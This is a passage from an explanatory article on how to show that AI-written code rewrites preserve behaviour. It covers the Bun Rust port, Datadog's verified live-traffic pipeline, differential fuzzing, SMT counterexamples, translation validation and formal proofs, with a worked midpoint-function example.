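Rust's compiler separately checks for some memory errors, though only outside unsafe code. Other copies of Claude also reviewed the changes, and Sumner compared a lot of the Rust with the original by hand, so "unreviewed" is too strong, but no person read all of the Rust closely.

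Kelley also disputes Sumner's statement that the team was already fuzzing Bun's functions around the clock before the port, saying the whole Bun team had told Zig's developers in calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Neither account includes records that would settle the matter. Kelley has an interest here too. Bun had been a prominent user of Zig and had donated $60,000 a year to its foundation, and the post describes a relationship that had soured well before the rewrite.

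Prisma, a database company whose hosting service runs customers' programs on Bun, reached a more favourable view after testing two failures from its own work. In one, a program repeatedly read the same stored file into memory and never got the memory back. With the last Zig version, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 reads, and the system eventually killed the program in a longer run. With the Rust preview, memory use peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads.

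The other failure occurred when Prisma paused an idle program and resumed it later. The program's database connections had died, but the older versions of Bun still treated them as live, so new queries waited forever. The Rust version recovered. Prisma launched its public beta on the preview because it would otherwise have had to release with known failures or maintain its own patched copy of Bun.

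Prisma limits its claim to the connection failures it tested in Bun, and it still wants people to audit the unsafe code and review the translation. Its results show that the Rust version was better for one demanding use, but not that the port preserved everything else.

### Datadog's check on live traffic

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has described a narrower kind of rewrite with a stricter comparison. In Chen and Nalla's *Closing the verification loop, Part 2*, a language model rewrites part of Unicron, a service that continually combines measurements such as processor load into the totals and averages on customers' dashboards. No person approves the result. The process has five stages:

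1. Datadog's system writes one customer's identity and list of queries directly into the function that combines the measurements.
2. The model writes faster versions over several generations.
3. A proof tool called Verus checks safety properties of the codec libraries, which decode the incoming messages.
4. The service runs each candidate on real messages that it held back from the optimiser. It reduces the output to a hash, a short fingerprint, and rejects the candidate if the hash differs from the baseline's, however fast the candidate is.
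5. The service switches to the accepted version without a restart. Batches already in progress finish on the old code.

On one workload, three generations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the rate from 7,106 to 26,263 messages a second, an increase of 270%. The old function compared every measurement with each of 100 filters in turn, while the new one looked up the right filter in one step, using a table built in advance. On a second workload, the rate increased by 541%.

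Holding back the messages keeps the model from fitting its code to them, and real messages may resemble actual use more closely than hand-written tests do. The domain is unusually small because each version only has to match the baseline for one customer and one set of queries. The service stores each version under that customer and configuration.

An exact hash can reject a harmless change. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. If the baseline keeps that digit, the reordered code fails the comparison. Such a false reject is a minor problem for Datadog.

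The proofs show, for example, that the decoding libraries don't read invalid memory or exceed the range of a number, but "verified" here doesn't mean that the model's new function has been proven to compute the right totals. A version that counted some measurements twice would still satisfy every property that Chen and Nalla list. Only the hash comparison could catch the error, and only if the held-back messages included a measurement of the kind that was counted twice.

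At 26,263 messages a second, a new version that is wrong on one message in a million would make a mistake about every 38 seconds. A random sample of 100,000 held-back messages would miss the fault about 90% of the time. A sample of three million would catch it 95% of the time, and the service could collect that many in about seven minutes even at the old speed. Chen and Nalla don't give their sample size or say whether they test each candidate on fresh messages or reuse the same ones for many candidates.

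Testing on more messages from the same hour would not show how the code handles a change in traffic. A customer might install new equipment next month that sends values the old messages never contained. Chen and Nalla stress that workloads shift constantly, which is why they want to keep rewriting the function. The pipeline they describe ends with the switch to new code. Datadog could extend the check by running the baseline on a sample of later messages and comparing the results, though this would slow the system somewhat.

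Datadog is the only source for all of this. Chen and Nalla measured the gains on a deliberately scaled-down service with two workloads. Their account shows that automatic acceptance on live traffic is technically possible, but they report no count of wrong results found after a switch, so it gives no evidence about how often the accepted code is wrong.

### Why these cases give no general failure rate

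Bun's 19 known regressions amount to about one for every 76 translated files, or one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. Neither figure is a failure rate, because the count stops on 8 July, before the first stable release, and includes only faults that somebody had found and traced to the port. The figures also don't reflect how widely each fault was felt, since a fault that affects one command counts the same as one that affects thousands of projects.

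Later bug reports could improve the count, but only after someone had sorted them by cause. For each fault in a Rust release, a tester could run the same program on version 1.3.14. If the fault occurs there too, the port inherited it. If not, the tester would still have to search the versions in between to learn whether the port or a later edit caused it. The published totals for Bun don't separate faults this way.

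The suite's detection rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many separate mistakes it caught or how many it missed. It evidently caught a great deal, since 972 test files failed at first, but one mistake can make many files fail.

Bun was a favourable case for an AI rewrite. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely attributes the result to a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on the model. At Anthropic's public prices, the work before the merge would have cost about $165,000. A team with a weak test suite and little knowledge of its code could expect different results, even with the same model.

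Publication also biases the evidence toward successes. Anthropic and Datadog both gain from showing that their methods work, while a company that abandons a rewrite has little reason to publish an account of it. To estimate a general rate, researchers would need to choose a group of rewrites before anyone knew how they had turned out, then search each one equally thoroughly for faults.

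## Evidence that shows a rewrite preserves behaviour

To show that a rewrite preserves behaviour, a check has to cover inputs outside the test suite. Some methods run the old and new code on many new inputs, while others use logic to reason about every input at once. Users of the stronger methods have to state exactly which inputs count, trust a mathematical model of the programming language and sometimes supply a proof.

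### Running both versions on fresh inputs

The easiest way to improve on a fixed test suite is differential fuzzing with inputs generated after the model finishes the rewrite. Datadog's comparison on held-back messages is much the same, but with real traffic. The tester needs an original that still runs, a source of valid inputs and a rule for comparing outputs, but doesn't need to understand the code.

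If a tester draws 2,000 inputs independently at random and finds no mismatch, the 3/n rule puts the mismatch rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. For example, testing 2,000 ordered pairs would never expose the change to the midpoint function.

*Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates C to Rust and tests the translation with a fuzzer. A language model translates a file, and the Rust compiler checks the result. A generated fuzzing program then calls the C and Rust functions with the same inputs and compares their outputs until it reaches a time limit. The system sends compiler errors and mismatches back to the model, which gets up to five attempts per run.

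The team tested 50 C files averaging 40 lines, 30 of them from car software. With GPT-4o mini, they estimated how often at least one of five runs would succeed:

| Attempts allowed per run | Files that compiled | Files with no mismatch found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% |
| Up to 2 | 98% | 78% |
| Up to 5 | 100% | 79% |

Almost all the gain came from the first round of feedback. Over 20 runs with each of three models, 46 of the 50 files got at least one translation that passed. Weiss and colleagues describe a clean fuzzer run as a strong indication of equivalence, not a proof. The model cannot memorise the fuzzer's inputs, because they are not a fixed list, but a wrong translation still has up to 25 chances to pass over five runs of five attempts. Translation usually failed for files of more than 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

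Random inputs are also very unlikely to expose a rewritten midpoint function that is wrong for only one of the 2^64 pairs of 32-bit numbers.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An SMT solver is a program that takes a list of conditions on unknown values and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist. To compare two versions of a function, a tool turns each into a formula and adds the condition that their results differ. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the versions agree on every input that meets the other conditions.

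The midpoint function can be written for a solver as follows. `BitVec 32` means a 32-bit number. `bvadd` adds, `bvsub` subtracts, `bvsdiv` divides and drops the fraction, and `bvsge` means "greater than or equal to".

```
(declare-const a (_ BitVec 32))
(declare-const b (_ BitVec 32))
(define-fun zero () (_ BitVec 32) (_ bv0 32))
(define-fun two () (_ BitVec 32) (_ bv2 32))
(define-fun old-mid () (_ BitVec 32)
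  (bvsdiv (bvadd a b) two))
(define-fun new-mid () (_ BitVec 32)
  (bvadd a (bvsdiv (bvsub b a) two)))

(assert (bvsge a zero))
(assert (bvsge b zero))
(assert (bvsge (bvadd a b) zero))   ; the sum does not overflow
(assert (distinct old-mid new-mid)) ; the results differ
(check-sat)
```

The third condition works because the sum of two non-negative numbers wraps round to a negative number when it overflows. The solver returns `sat`, which means a counterexample exists, and can print one. For example, the old code gives 6 for the pair (10, 3) and the new code gives 7, though a solver may return a different pair.

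Adding `(assert (bvsle a b))` restricts the query to pairs where `a` ≤ `b`. The solver then returns `unsat`, so the versions agree on every such non-negative pair whose sum doesn't overflow. There are about 1.15 × 10^18 of these pairs, and running them all at a billion per second would take more than 36 years.

This case is simple enough to prove by hand. Let d = b − a, so that a + b = 2a + d. When 0 ≤ a ≤ b, neither d nor 2a + d is negative, so dropping the fraction rounds both down, and

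(2a + d) / 2 = a + d / 2.

The new code can't overflow either, because d is no larger than b and the result lies between a and b. The proof doesn't hold when d is negative, as it is for (10, 3), because dropping the fraction then rounds d / 2 up instead of down.

If the formula is manageable, a solver finds a mistake that affects only one of 2^64 input pairs as readily as one that affects many. Formulas become much harder to solve when the code multiplies unknown numbers, moves data around memory or contains loops, and the solver may run out of time.

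### A wrong rewrite that passed a symbolic check

Loops are difficult to check because the number of passes isn't known in advance. A bounded symbolic check copies the loop body k times and compares the original and rewritten code only on runs that need at most k passes. A successful check proves that the two versions agree on those runs, but it doesn't cover longer ones.

*VecTrans* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of check with ordinary tests. The system rewrites loops so that a compiler can vectorise them, that is, process several array elements with one instruction. One loop in the paper's collection adds the middle element of an array to values from a second array and stores the results in the first. The compiler does not vectorise this loop because the middle element changes halfway through. The model splits the loop at that point and saves the middle value in a variable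 for each half.

Each round has four steps:

1. The model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites the function.
2. The compiler reports any errors and lists the loops that it managed to vectorise.
3. Tests compare the outputs. The model writes these tests once, at the start, and the system confirms that they pass on the original and fail on a deliberately broken version.
4. A tool called Alive2 compares the two versions in the compiler's internal language. It reports that they are equivalent, reports a difference, runs out of time or stops with an error.

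Zheng and colleagues tried the system on 51 functions that compilers had failed to vectorise. The model could take up to 20 rounds per function and received the results of each round.

| Outcome | Functions |
|---|---|
| Passed both checks, and the compiler vectorised it | 24 |
| Passed both checks but was wrong | 1 |
| Reached the limit of 20 rounds | 9 |
| Model found no benefit in vectorising | 15 |
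| Model stopped early, wrongly believing the code was already optimised | 2 |

The 24 successes ran 1.77 times as fast on average, and model fees came to about 1.2 cents per function. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many attempts Alive2 proved, refuted or left undecided. Removing Alive2 cut the share of functions vectorised from 46% to 33%, and removing the tests instead cut it to 25%. The tests caught more mistakes because Alive2 can't handle some complicated functions.

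The original loop goes through an array `d`, updates an element of another array at each step, and stops at the first negative value in `d`. The wrong rewrite searches the whole of `d` first and, if it finds a negative value, returns without updating anything. For `d` = (1, 1, −1), the original updates two elements and the rewrite updates none.

The tests missed this because their random values were mostly positive. Alive2 missed it because it checks only a fixed number of passes through a loop. The two versions first differ when the second value is negative and the first is not, which takes two passes to reach, so a check limited to one pass would not detect the difference.

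A bounded check of k passes can be a full proof if the loop never needs more than k. Binary search halves the range it searches on each pass, so it needs at most 31 passes for a list of up to 2^30 entries, about a billion. A check of 31 passes would cover every such list, if the solver could finish it.

### Proving one pair equivalent

Translation validation is a way to prove that a particular rewrite matches its original. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced the name in 1998 for checking a compiler's output each time it runs, instead of proving the compiler itself correct. The approach suits language models because a tool may be able to check what a model wrote even though nobody can prove the model correct. The original program serves as the specification, so the user doesn't need to describe what the program is for, though someone still has to state the domain and the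 observables.

For loops of any length, the proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true before every pass. Take a binary search of a list with n entries, in which the only change is the midpoint formula. A suitable invariant is that both versions have the same lower and upper positions, that the lower position is at least 0, and that the upper one is less than n. The proof has three parts:

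1. Both searches start with the lower position at 0 and the upper at n − 1, so the invariant is true at the start.
2. Suppose it is true before some pass. The loop continues only while the lower position is no greater than the upper. If n is at most 2^30, their sum can't overflow, so the solver's result applies and both versions compute the same midpoint. They look at the same entry and move the same position, so the invariant is still true afterwards.
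3. When the loops end, both versions return the same answer.

This proves something that the earlier solver query only assumed, that the midpoint line never receives a pair like (10, 3).

Tools that check compilers usually require refinement instead of strict equivalence. The rewrite must give the same result as the original wherever that result is defined, but may do anything where the original's behaviour is undefined. On (1,500,000,000, 2,000,000,000), the old midpoint sum overflows, so any answer from the new code is acceptable. On (−2,000,000,000, 2,000,000,000), the old code returns 0 and the new code overflows, so the rewrite fails. If the new code were the original and the old code the rewrite, the rewrite would fail on the first input and pass on the second.

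The main difficulty is finding the invariants. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post from the makers of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, notes that users often have to supply them when the tool can't finish a proof alone, and that most developers have never learned how. The post introduces a tool that uses language models to suggest invariants. A wrong suggestion does little harm because the proof tool fails to verify it. If the proof never succeeds, the owner of a rewrite can keep the old code.

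Translating between languages adds another difficulty, because the tool has to reason about both languages together. Weiss and colleagues describe how an earlier system, VERT (2024), avoids this. It compiles the original program to WebAssembly, a low-level format, and mechanically converts that into working but unreadable Rust. The language model writes a readable Rust version, and the system compares the two. The check then depends on the mechanical conversion being right.

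Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification for translations between Rocq and Lean, two languages for writing proofs that a computer can check. People define once how to generate the correctness statement for any translation task, and AI writes the translations and proofs. These proofs are easier than they would be for C because Rocq and Lean have exact mathematical definitions. The result is encouraging for rewrites of pure functions, which only compute a result from their arguments. It is weaker evidence about moving a large C program to Rust, because such a program may also use files and shared memory.

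### Full proof, and the model behind it

Proving the rewriting tool correct removes the need to check each result. The best-known example is CompCert, an optimising C compiler that researchers proved correct in Rocq. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. According to Dafny, CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

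Language models are reducing the effort that proofs take, and their unreliability matters much less here than in ordinary programming. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker will reject any bad proof a model hallucinates and make the model try again. Repeated attempts don't make a wrong acceptance more likely, as they do with a fixed test suite, because a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs and a false statement has none.

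A true statement can still be about the wrong thing. Here is a short theorem in Lean about the two midpoint formulas, where `Int` means a whole number of any size and `omega` is an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic:

```
theorem midpoint_same (a b : Int) :
    (a + b) / 2 = a + (b - a) / 2 := by omega
```

The theorem has no condition that a ≤ b, and it is true. Lean's `/` rounds −7/2 down to −4, so the new formula gives 10 − 4 = 6 on (10, 3), the same as the old one. Lean's whole numbers never overflow either. Someone who used this theorem to approve the C rewrite would be wrong on both counts, even though the proof has no mistakes. (In Python, where `//` also rounds down and whole numbers have no size limit, the same rewrite really is safe for every pair of integers.)

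*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a much larger project in which a mathematical copy could differ from the original program. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

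Lean checks the theorems about the copies, but only testing checks whether the copies behave like CPython. A single test on (10, 3) would have shown that the midpoint theorem above uses the wrong division. A rarer mismatch could go undetected in tens of thousands of tests, and any proof that relied on it would not apply to the real program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model.

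A proof about compiled machine code holds even if the compiler has bugs, though it still depends on a model of the processor. It also covers only that compiled program, so a new compiler version can require a new proof.

### Proving that code can't crash is different

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on generated inputs to check for crashes. It expressed each test's expected result as a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and Rocq's checker confirmed it. These proofs cover every input up to a size limit, rather than only the inputs that the fuzzer tried.

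EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports Claude's proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. The work took a few weeks.

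The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Where Claude had to change a library before proving it correct, the proof covers the repaired code, not the version already in use.

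None of this shows that a rewrite preserves behaviour. On non-negative pairs whose sum does not overflow, both versions of the midpoint function can be proved crash-free, even though they disagree on (10, 3). A function that always returned 0 could be proved crash-free too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the related point that logic bugs, in which software breaks its own implicit rules, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

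But the same method could prove equivalence with a different test, one that runs the old and new code on the same input and asserts that the outputs match. Proving that this assertion never fails would prove equivalence for every input under the size limit. This was not a goal of the 123-library project, and such proofs would probably be harder, since they have to account for exactly what both programs compute.

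Proofs of security properties can go well beyond showing that code doesn't crash, but still not show that a rewrite behaves the same as the original. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. One property is forward secrecy, meaning that an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. They apply to the unmodified code, compiled for the processors used in most phones.

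A rewrite of libsignal could keep all those properties and still break the app. For example, if it mixed a different fixed label into each key than the old version did, two copies of the new version could exchange messages just as securely, but neither could read messages from the old version.

Proving that a rewrite meets a complete functional specification comes closer to showing that it preserves behaviour. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, conforms to the published standard RFC 1950. *log who watches the watchers* describes a separate project in which ten agents built a new implementation of zlib, called lean-zip, and proved properties of it. If two programs both meet a specification that allows only one output for each input, they must be equivalent. This argument could work for decompression, because a valid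 file has only one correct output, but it fails for compression, because many different compressed files unpack to the same data. Two correct compressors can therefore produce different bytes, which matters for any program that compares or stores a fingerprint of the compressed file.

### Inspecting a transformation once

A model that has to make the same kind of change in hundreds of places can write a program to do it instead of editing each place itself. *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The model saw three examples of code before and after a change and described the rule in words, revising the description up to ten times. It then wrote a program to apply the rule. The system ran the program on ten examples, and the model had up to 50 attempts to correct it.

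The test covered 16 kinds of change to Python code, with programs averaging 11 lines.

| | Model edits each program | Model writes a transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that exactly matched the expected code | 60% | 95% |
| Places for a change that it found | 100% | 99% |
| What a person reviews | Every edited program | About 34 lines per kind of change |

The first row counts any departure from the expected code as an error, so some of the 40% of direct edits that didn't match may have been harmless. Current models would presumably do better at direct editing too. One short program can replace any number of separate edits, so it is easier to review however skilled the model is. The program also behaves the same way every time. Simple arithmetic rules needed 1.5 attempts on average, and larger optimisations needed 11.8.

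One of the 16 rules replaces x ÷ 1 with x. This can change what a Python program prints, because `5 / 1` gives 5.0 and not 5. The mistake would appear wherever the rule applied, unless someone noticed it while reading the transformation and fixed it for every program at once. Cummins and colleagues measured whether the transformations matched the examples, not whether the examples preserved behaviour.

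The midpoint rule replaces `(x + y) / 2` with `x + (y - x) / 2`. A solver can prove once that the rule is safe when 0 ≤ x ≤ y and x + y doesn't overflow. The transformation still has to establish that condition in each place, which it can't do from the line alone. It could use a solver to prove the condition from the surrounding code and skip any place where the solver fails. It would then update binary searches but leave the old formula in a public function that accepts numbers in any order.

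*lf-lean* applies the same idea to proofs. People check one generator of correctness statements, so their work doesn't grow with the number of translations. The approach is useful for large, repetitive migrations but offers little for a single unusual optimisation, where the transformation would be as long as the edit and nobody would reuse it.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Four kinds of behaviour need extra care, because two programs can agree on every input in an ordinary comparison and still differ in use.

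When several threads share data, the result can depend on which thread runs first. The old midpoint formula reads `a` once, and the new one reads it twice. Suppose the shared variable `a` starts at 0, `b` is 10, and another thread changes `a` to 10 between the two reads. The new code can then return 0 + (10 − 10) / 2 = 0, while the old code could return only 5 or 10. Running both versions a million times might never produce that timing, and a proof about single-threaded programs doesn't cover it.

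**Floating point.** Rounding can make algebraically equal formulas give different results. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, with a = 1 and b = −0.9999999999999999, the old formula gives about 5.6 × 10^−17 and the new one gives 0. Zheng and colleagues also compiled their code with an option that lets the compiler reorder such arithmetic, and Alive2 checked the code before the compiler vectorised it. Passing that check therefore doesn't guarantee identical digits in the final program.

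A proof that the original and rewritten code produce the same outputs doesn't show that they take the same time to run. Repeated measurements can support a claim that the new code is faster, but they can't show that an attacker can't learn anything about a secret key from its running time.

When the original code has undefined behaviour, whether a rewrite preserves its behaviour depends on whether the reference is the C standard or the compiled program. If the compiled midpoint function wraps round on overflow, as it often will, the old version returns −397,483,648 for 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, while the new one returns 1,750,000,000. The standard permits this change, but a caller that relied on the old number would be affected.

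| Claim about the rewrite | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| It gives the recorded answers | A pass on the fixed suite |
| It differs on fewer than about 0.15% of inputs from a stated distribution, with 95% confidence | 2,000 independent random inputs, drawn after the rewrite was finished, with no mismatch |
| It matches the original on every run of up to k loop passes | A bounded symbolic check to depth k that finishes without a timeout |
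| It matches the original on every input in a stated domain | Exhaustive comparison, or a proof for this pair of programs |
| It is safe where the program uses it | The evidence in the previous row, plus proof that callers stay within the domain |
| Every rewrite by a given tool is faithful | A proof of the tool, or of each rule together with a check of its conditions in every place |
| It never crashes or misuses memory | A proof of that property, which is no evidence that its answers are right |
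| It conforms to a published standard | A proof against a formal version of the standard that people have checked |
| It matches the original when threads share data | A proof or exhaustive search that covers every permitted order of events |
| Its floating-point results are identical | A proof that uses the exact rounding rules and covers the compiler settings in use |
| Its floating-point results stay within a tolerance | A proved limit on the error over the stated range of inputs |
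| It is faster | Repeated timings of both versions on the target machine with realistic inputs |
| Its running time reveals no secrets | A proof that secrets don't affect the compiled code's timing, under a model of the processor |
| It matches the original even where C leaves behaviour undefined | A proof or exhaustive comparison of the compiled programs, valid only for those compiled versions |
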